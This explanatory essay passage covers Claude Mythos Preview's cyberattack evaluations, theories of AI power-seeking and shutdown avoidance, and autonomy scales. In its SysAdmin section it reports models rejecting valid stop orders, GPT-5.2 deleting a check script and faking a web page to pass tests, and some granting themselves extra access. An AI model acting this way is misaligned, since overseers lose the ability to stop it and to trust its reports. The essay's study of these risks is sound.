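Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only a few organisations. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities that people had overlooked. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make a program do something its makers never intended. The makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, so the same skill is useful to both intruders and makers. Anthropic also announced and partly funded a cybersecurity consortium.

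To support the claim, Anthropic published results showing that Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, calls this solid incremental progress and points out that models have been finding vulnerabilities for several years. The same results can sound more alarming when stated as failure rates, which fell by about half, from 33.4 per cent to 16.9.

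The other widely repeated number came from a test involving the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned a known flaw into a working attack 1 per cent of the time, and Mythos did so 72 per cent of the time. This figure drew the most criticism because the target was not the browser people actually use.

Newport also complained that outsiders could hardly judge the model while Anthropic kept it private. Any restricted release has this problem, because it keeps out most of the people who might have shown that the claim was exaggerated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outsiders that had access.

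### The institute's simulated network

AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed over 85 per cent of the easier "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored about the same on those.

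The difference was much clearer on a longer test. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first looking around to gaining complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

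Models with similar scores on single tasks can get very different results on a long one, because errors accumulate. A model that has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and has to stop at its first failure, would complete 32 steps in a row about 19 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. In real attempts a model can retry a failed step, but a small gain in reliability can still make it succeed often at long tasks where it used to fail often.

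In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial part. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that XBOW, a security firm, separately confirmed the model's strength in analysing source code.

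Ten attempts are too few to conclude that Mythos became twice as capable in a month. If the two checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, the newer one could still do better by three or more attempts up to 13 per cent of the time through luck. By the usual statistical method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It is much safer to conclude that a model can sometimes complete the whole sequence, because a single genuine success is enough to establish that.

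OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as Mythos in April. A company that withholds a model can therefore delay the spread of its capabilities only until a competitor catches up, as OpenAI found when other groups replicated GPT-2. Anthropic also held back only briefly, releasing two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended both on 12 June to comply with American export controls and restored them on 1 July.

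AISI noted that its test networks had no human defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often run. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

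These gaps all make the test easier than real life, but AISI also made it harder by capping each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, so a patient attacker with more money might get further. The tests had no defenders and don't show whether extra spending would offset their effect, so AISI planned to build networks with active monitoring.

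Software maintainers can supply a different kind of evidence, because they have to decide whether each reported flaw is real and then fix it. AISI wrote in May that cyber defenders had reported "significant advances in vulnerability discovery" with recent models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was optimistic enough to title an April post *The zero-days are numbered*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. A reader commenting on the Linux news site LWN's item about that post was less impressed. In *another positive from the blog*, aphedges (2026) mentioned an essay comparing Anthropic's publicity with its research report, and thought the claims in the report were much weaker than those in the publicity. One reader's comment is slight evidence, but it is useful to compare any company's announcement with its research report.

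### Marcus's three reasons

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the best-known case against the announcement a day after it appeared, before AISI had published anything. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that "I feel that we were played". He argued that the browser test was too easy, that cheaper models could find similar flaws, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

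The browser test was easier than real life because Anthropic had switched off the sandbox, the part of a browser that limits the damage a malicious web page can do. *Against credulous AI hype* makes the same objection, saying that the test copied Firefox but left out critical defences. It calls the comparison of 72 per cent with 1 per cent "selective and misleading" when a writer repeats it without that information. The objection is still valid, and testing on AISI's networks doesn't resolve it because they lack defences too. But Opus 4.6 almost always failed against the same weakened browser, so the test still shows a large difference between the two models. It doesn't show how often Mythos would succeed against a browser in ordinary use.

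The objection about cheaper models has been only partly answered. Marcus wrote that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, could do "a fair amount" of what Mythos did once somebody had simplified the task. That simplification matters a great deal, because a person who is handed the one faulty page of a long contract may spot a mistake that they couldn't find in the whole document. AISI's simulated network requires more than spotting a flaw, and Mythos did clearly better on it than Opus 4.6. However, the models that AISI named in its comparison all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results don't show how far behind the best open model was.

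False alarms complicate this comparison further. None of the published success rates includes a false-positive rate, the share of harmless code that a model wrongly reports as faulty, and critics rightly object to this omission. Suppose two models each find 10 real flaws in a program, but one also sends its maintainers 20 false reports and the other sends 2,000. They would have the same success count, but the maintainers would much prefer the first. AISI's exercises avoid part of the problem, because a model can't retrieve a hidden text by imagining a flaw, but they don't measure how many false reports a maintainer should expect.

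Marcus's third reason, that Mythos was on the existing trend, has held up worst, at least for computer security. AISI tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also can't measure the jump well, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

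Marcus may still be right about general ability. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared Mythos with other models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam found that Anthropic's models had jumped above their earlier trend but that the industry had not sped up, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to only slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Even if Naam is right, a model that is average for its time in most subjects can still be exceptional in one.

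A model can be dangerous even if its abilities are in line with the existing trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so their abilities can reach a dangerous level without a sudden jump. "Incremental" is a good reply to a claim of a breakthrough, but a poor one to a claim that models can now break into small companies.

Marcus called the demonstration proof that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order", but not an immediate threat. He never said that the model was harmless. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he admitted that he couldn't tell how serious the situation was and renewed his call for regulation. AISI's results are close to that position, since they show a real ability against weak targets but leave the model's ability against strong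 ones in doubt.

### An ability on request

A success in a test like AISI's is better evidence of what a model can do than a failure. Completing the 32 steps proved that Mythos could do it, whereas a model may fail because it lacks the skill or because it ran out of budget or got stuck on something unrelated to that skill. For that reason, AISI warned in April that Mythos's failure at "Cooling Tower" did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version succeeded at the same test within weeks.

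AISI's staff explicitly directed Mythos to attack and gave it access to an undefended network. Both results therefore measure its capability, and neither is evidence about what it would do unasked. The results bear directly on Anthropic's warning about misuse, because attackers might direct the model in the same way.

The same limit applies to GPT-2, but few people noticed in 2019 because GPT-2 only continued a user's text and had little opportunity to do anything else. Mythos can take dozens of steps across a network without a person approving each one, so its propensity to attack matters as well as its skill. To measure that propensity, a tester would have to give the model an ordinary job on a network full of vulnerable machines, without mentioning attacks, and count how often it attacked them anyway.

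## Why would a capable system act against its operators without being told to?

AI theorists usually answer that operators can get in the way. A machine can't finish its job once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no feelings about that person. This answer combines two claims, that an intelligent system could have almost any goal and that almost any goal gives it reason to do the same few things. Together they offer some support for the premise that a capable system outside human control would act against people's interests, which is only an assumption in the gorilla comparison.

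### Any goal, but the same means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach an end, doesn't commit a system to any particular end. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a brilliant system whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Anyone who hopes that a clever enough machine would realise that people matter more than paperclips therefore has to explain why cleverness would lead it to that conclusion.

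The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't predict which goals a developer's training will produce. A chess grandmaster could want to lose every game, for example, but this is unlikely. The philosopher Gallow notes that one might expect a system trained for a task to want to do that task, rather than to have a goal picked at random from all possible ones. He sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument, but it comes up in almost every dispute about the theory.

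Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, which are things wanted for the sake of something else, as most people want money. Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. Bostrom listed several such goals: staying in existence, keeping the final goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) groups many of these together as forms of power and repeats Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee, and which can foresee that being switched off would prevent the delivery, has a reason to keep people away from the switch even if it doesn't fear death.

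Michael Shermer suspects that this argument projects human nature onto machines, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) names the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the other critics who suspect the same. A machine can certainly be intelligent without craving dominance, but the coffee robot has a reason to guard its off switch even without that craving.

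A critic can also ask why a machine should have goals at all. Gallow points out that most technology works without wanting anything, except in a metaphorical sense. Tarsney answers that a language model isn't much of an agent by itself, but people build it into systems that make and carry out plans, because such systems can replace human labour. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build machines that behave as if they had goals, whatever goes on inside them.

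Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Bostrom makes the same point with a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, people might interfere, and their bodies and cities contain material it could use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still argued in 2025 that an AI's indifference to people is enough to cause disaster.

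Indifference alone harms nobody. The pi machine is frightening because it is also powerful and no number of digits would satisfy its goal. Gallow contrasts it with a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would gain nothing by hoarding resources or taking people apart for their atoms, which would only delay the milk. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on what proportion of the goals AI systems might really have are like the pi machine's rather than the milk carrier's. Whether an indifferent system could overcome human resistance is a separate question.

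### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and his colleagues tried to settle the dispute about human nature with mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states, such as the positions in a maze. At each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state. Each state has a reward, and the rewards together represent the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The researchers keep the map of states fixed, vary the rewards, and examine what optimal policies usually do.

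They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, the definition is:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. R(*s*) is the reward at *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The average covers all the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

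Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one neighbour has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. More choice gives a higher reward on average, even before anyone knows which states the agent is rewarded for reaching.

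A toy case shows how an agent can come to avoid shutdown without placing any special value on its own existence. The agent can accept shutdown or stay on and choose among N other end states. It remains for ever in the state it picks, and it seeks the highest long-run reward. If all N + 1 rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(N + 1). With N = 3, an optimal agent avoids shutdown in 75 per cent of cases, because staying on lets it reach three of the four end states.

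The result depends heavily on where the rewards come from. The table gives the share of cases in which an optimal agent avoids shutdown under different assumptions.

| Where the rewards come from | N = 3 | N = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | 75% | 99% |
| Nothing after shutdown, something in every other state | 100% | 100% |
| One draw for shutdown, one draw shared by all the alternatives | 50% | 50% |
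| Independent draws from 0 to 1, with a bonus of 0.5 for shutdown | 27% | 49% |
| Training makes shutdown the best state nine times in ten; otherwise independent draws | 7.5% | 9.9% |

Russell's robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee, so it earns nothing after shutdown. It therefore has a stronger reason to stay on than a random agent does, but only until the coffee arrives. A bonus for shutdown weakens the reason to stay on. Half the time, the value drawn for shutdown is above 0.5, and the bonus then lifts it above anything the alternatives can offer, however many there are. If training usually makes shutdown the best state, the number of alternatives hardly matters. Even so, an agent that resists its off switch in 7.5 per cent of cases would be alarming in a power station.

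Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require independent draws. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling the rewards. If shutdown is one of four end states, and the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are 24 ways to assign them, and only 6 give shutdown the 3. When shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could settle in some other state instead, at least as many shuffles favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

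The researchers use the video game Pac-Man as an example. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the scoring system with others, most of which look nothing like the original. Under most of these scoring systems, the best long-run policy still avoids running straight into a ghost, because a dead player is stuck on one final screen while a living one can reach thousands of different situations.

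However, the theorem covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely, and real systems meet neither condition. Even for these ideal agents, gaining power isn't always the best move, because in some environments it would delay them in reaching most goals. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply more widely. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

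### Shuffled goals and trained ones

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem predicts very little about how a particular agent will behave, because developers don't choose a system's goals by shuffling values among outcomes. He uses himself as an example: he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

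The philosopher Thorstad is right about what the theorem proves. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely in practice than others. But Thorstad's example is reassuring only if training forms a machine's values about as reliably as an upbringing forms a person's, and people already have a good deal in common before their upbringing begins.

Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that looks for the quickest cure for cancer and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks that failures like the one with the keys occur mostly in simple systems, and that a language model understands why nobody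 wants the tumours. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to find the quickest cure, and it refused to infect anyone.

The refusal shows that the model knew what people would want it to say, which is some evidence against the idea that machines interpret instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do because, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that hoped to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

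Researchers later tried to apply the theorems to trained goals as well as random ones. One chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency to seek power also holds for a broad class of decision-makers that people can direct toward different goals. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns any of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

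The coffee robot illustrates the idea of compatible goals. Suppose its training rewarded deliveries and never involved an off switch. The robot might have learned either "deliver coffee" or "deliver coffee and stop when someone tells you to", because both would have earned the same rewards. This is a proper answer to Thorstad because it explains how a dangerous goal could survive training that looked successful.

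It doesn't fully answer his objection, though, because counting the compatible goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Developers can also add examples in which the robot earns its reward by stopping, which would rule out some of the dangerous goals. *The Veto Variable* mentions a further difficulty, that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. If he is right, theorems about agents that maximise reward may describe a kind of machine that training doesn't produce.

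Thorstad also argues that the counting proves little by imagining that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going in. So either designers could make agents safe by building them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and ignore how many there are. In the second case, the number of states available outside shutdown also gives little reason to expect an agent to resist being shut down.

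The toy case supports this point, since avoidance falls to 50 per cent when all the alternatives are worth the same, whether there are 3 of them or 99. A defender of the theorem can reasonably reply that states of the outside world do differ, at least for an agent whose goal concerns that world, because a warehouse full of paperclips is not the same as an empty one. But this reply depends on knowing what sort of thing the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

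### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Even if power would help with nearly every goal, an agent might not think it worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of what he wants, but he isn't trying to get it, because the attempt would take up his life and probably fail. Thorstad could use money too, but he doesn't rob banks, since he also cares about other people and the law. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things are useful to them. Gallow and Thorstad both think this step needs its own argument.

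Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would require much more than the pursuit of some power. He hopes for a salary every month, which is also a way of seeking resources, and nobody feels threatened by it. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on agents wanting power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorem shows at best that agents would avoid shutdown, which an agent might do by being too useful to switch off.

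Some people reply that gaining power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent system, so it would have less reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the system's desires. He seems to overlook that the risk of failure is a drawback for almost any goal, and that greater ability reduces it. But he is right that ability doesn't reduce every drawback, because an agent that cares about people would still count harm to them against a plan, however easily the plan would succeed.

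Gallow then tests instrumental convergence by granting its assumption that an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer any possible world to any other. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two. If the acts are staying on and shutting down, it has a 50% chance of choosing to shut down.

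This is consistent with the figure of 75 per cent in the toy case, because an agent that stays on there can then pick its favourite of three end states. If chance picked the state instead, the agent would be comparing shutdown with an average of three rewards, and with a symmetric distribution it would prefer each option half the time. The other 25 percentage points come entirely from the agent's choice of end state.

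Gallow's own results agree with this. When decisions come in a sequence, he finds that random desires produce a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards acts that leave less to chance. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, and notes that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

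Two other papers would weaken that support further. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, whereas one of the biases Gallow accepts is toward preserving them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and examines whether existing accounts can support a dangerous form of convergence.

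However, Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires and three available acts will choose any given one at least a quarter of the time, provided that it can care about the differences between their consequences. If one of those acts is disabling the off switch, even a 25 per cent chance is far too high. So the absence of a bias towards power offers little safety by itself. The system needs a strong bias against seizing power, which has to come from training or design.

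The philosopher Tarsney considers Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms and defends what he calls a grain of truth in the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles between them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is often the better position, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have followed its death.

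Most real choices are more complicated, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will rule out the fourth, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 will raise the probability of that outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

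Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will do when nobody knows anything about their goals. One person's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

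The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of taking over, unless they expect to do very well without trying or would lose a lot by trying. It predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where rivals make pursuing power risky.

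He doesn't claim that the whole argument for catastrophe succeeds, since developers may turn out to be good at giving agents safe goals. But he says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a fair response to Thorstad, who asks for an argument strong enough to show that catastrophic power-seeking is likely.

### Seven models as system administrators

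Today's models have no prospect of absolute power, but an experiment can test whether they take more power than they need when it is merely convenient. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models the job of running a Linux computer inside an isolated test environment. Each run consisted of 10 maintenance and security tasks in a fixed order, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model completed 10 runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 overall.

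The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete honestly but in which extra power might look useful. For example, a model that has to create a user account for an auditor might also give itself full administrator rights without a password. The researchers counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. In some conditions they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, or that they would review its work for shortcuts.

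Another AI model acted as judge, reading the logs and flagging 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers agreed about 40 of those, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five were between 0.28 and 1.54 per cent. In at least some of its cases, Gemini had carried on to the next task on its list without waiting for instructions, which the researchers attributed to hallucination. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so it could recognise blatant cases.

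If models protected themselves by default, the threat of termination should have made them seek power more often. The judge flagged 2 per cent of tasks when the instructions contained neither the threat nor the review warning, 1 per cent with the threat alone, 2.14 per cent with the review warning alone, and 2.14 per cent with both. Each condition had 700 tasks, so these rates differ by at most 8 cases. There is no sign that the threat increased power-seeking overall, but the average could easily hide an effect on one or two models.

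Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat of termination. When its pass rate fell below 70 per cent, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it wrote openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold. This is close to the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but in about as harmless a form as possible. The model tried to avoid termination by doing its job better, and it never gave itself extra privileges or concealed anything.

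The models were much less obedient when the researchers told them to stop. Partway through some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert with a valid code, ordering the model to abandon its work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 per cent of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, as resistance to a change of goal, so the power-seeking rates leave them out, even though their own definition of power-seeking includes resistance to termination and oversight.

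The models' stated reasons differed from the coffee robot's. Opus 4.6 argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user's message rather than through the channel for system instructions. The researchers could not use that channel partway through a conversation with a Claude model. GPT-5.2 demanded signed credentials. Such suspicion may be reasonable, just as a bank clerk may be doing her job well when she refuses a stranger's orders over the telephone, even if the stranger knows the password. But an operator who urgently needs to stop a system has the same problem whether the system resists out of suspicion or to preserve itself.

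Cheating was more common than power-seeking in some models. GPT-5.2's average score for gaming the tests was 0.084, compared with 0.02 for power-seeking. After 15 turns of failing to set up a server, it deleted the script meant to check its work. In another task it couldn't get the expected page from a website, so it served a fake copy from its own machine and redirected the address there. Nobody had told it to do either. Wiener's bottle factory fits this behaviour better than Bostrom's pi machine, because the system pursued the measure of success instead of the purpose behind it, and it didn't need a general drive for power to do so.

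Power-seeking occurred in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took 5 or fewer. This fits the theory, since an agent that is stuck has more use for extra access, but models may also become more confused as a task goes on. Gemini's hallucinations could account for some of the pattern.

The low rates may also understate the true ones. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, found no mistakes, and assumed that it was right about the rest. The researchers had also adjusted the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. Grok 4 Fast had no cases in 400 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 90 cases a day.

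These results are evidence against the idea that current models readily seek power while doing ordinary work. They are much weaker evidence about the agents for which Tarsney thinks the prediction is strongest, since a model with 25 turns on an isolated computer has little to gain from taking it over. The study also didn't include later, more capable models such as Claude Mythos. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents on work that lasts for days or weeks, in which small gains in control could add up to a real advantage.

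## What does autonomy add to capability?

The seven models that worked as system administrators had limited time, access to only one computer and a list of tasks written by somebody else. Loosening any of those limits would make a model more autonomous in the everyday sense without making it more skilful. But the limits concern three different things: how long a system works unsupervised, what it may access, and how far it sets its own subgoals, the smaller aims it pursues on the way to its assigned goal.

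A job can involve long unsupervised work, access to something vital, or freedom to interpret instructions, with little of the other two. A lighthouse keeper may work alone for months, but he can only tend the lamp. A trainee surgeon can operate on a patient's heart, but a consultant watches every cut. A wedding planner told only to "make it lovely" decides for herself what that means, but she can't spend any money without a signature.

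In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's "agency", which is what it can do with its tools, from its "autonomy", which is how far it operates without its user. By this definition, an agent that has only a calculator but runs constantly in the background, doing sums that nobody checks, is more autonomous than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. Tools and access are affordances rather than autonomy, so a warning that a system is "highly autonomous" may be about its access.

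Time matters because it gives a system more chances to go wrong. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the job properly, stop safely (by telling a person that the job can't be done, for instance), or overstep, which means doing something outside its permitted scope that takes effect. Otherwise it tries again. If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the probability that the agent oversteps within K attempts is:

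F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e is the chance of overstepping at each attempt, and h is the chance that the attempt ends the job in any of the three ways.

Suppose an agent is given an impossible task and has a 1 per cent chance of overstepping at each attempt (the figures here are invented). If it never gives up, it has about a 10 per cent chance of overstepping within 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 100. If it also has a 4 per cent chance of stopping safely at each attempt, those figures fall to 8 and 20 per cent. Whether the agent knows when to stop therefore matters much more over a long job than a short one.

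The length of task that a model can complete is a measure of capability, and it is easy to confuse with how long the model works without a person's approval. A model that can do a day's work may still need approval every minute.

### A chatbot, a coding agent and a trading program

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role they leave to the user:

1. As an *operator*, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
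2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise intervene.

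An imagined example is meant to show that the five levels of autonomy don't depend on capability. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and its user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user reads reports. At level 5 it finds the literature, downloads data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for their own use, has adopted the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

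This scale puts a "copilot" that suggests code while a programmer types at level 1 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, but it measures only the user's involvement. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates several properties separately, each from 0 to 5. "Efficacy" combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. "Goal complexity" rises as an agent breaks a goal into more subgoals and has to balance them against each other.

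| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A trading program that places its own orders (estimated) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Of these systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is the closest to a coding agent, though it dates from 2024 and current agents would probably rate higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not rate a trading program, so the last row applies their definitions to one. The program works alone in normal markets and leaves abnormal ones to people. Like AlphaGo, it pursues a single goal through a complicated series of moves. Its efficacy is harder to rate because their scale covers simulated surroundings, effects that pass through people, and physical objects, whereas a trading program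 can move millions of dollars without involving a person or an object.

AlphaGo has the same autonomy rating as Claude with tools and plays Go better than any human, but it can affect only the result of a game. The trading program may be able to analyze only prices, yet it has access to real money and acts faster than anyone can check. In 2012, faulty trading software caused enormous losses at the American firm Knight Capital before staff could stop it.

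*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of general-purpose agents, but a fast trading program comes close to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the people running it can watch it and switch it off but can't approve each order. This arrangement is tolerable because the program can do very few things and its owners can cap its spending.

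### Advice without action

If capability and autonomy are separate, people could in principle build a highly capable system that only advises them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this idea in 2011, calling it "tool AI". He later criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which he can ignore.

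According to Karnofsky, an agent and a tool differ in one step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given what they know. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. The calculation can be equally clever in both. He thought a tool might misunderstand a question and give a bad answer, but saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because it isn't instructed to bring the action about.

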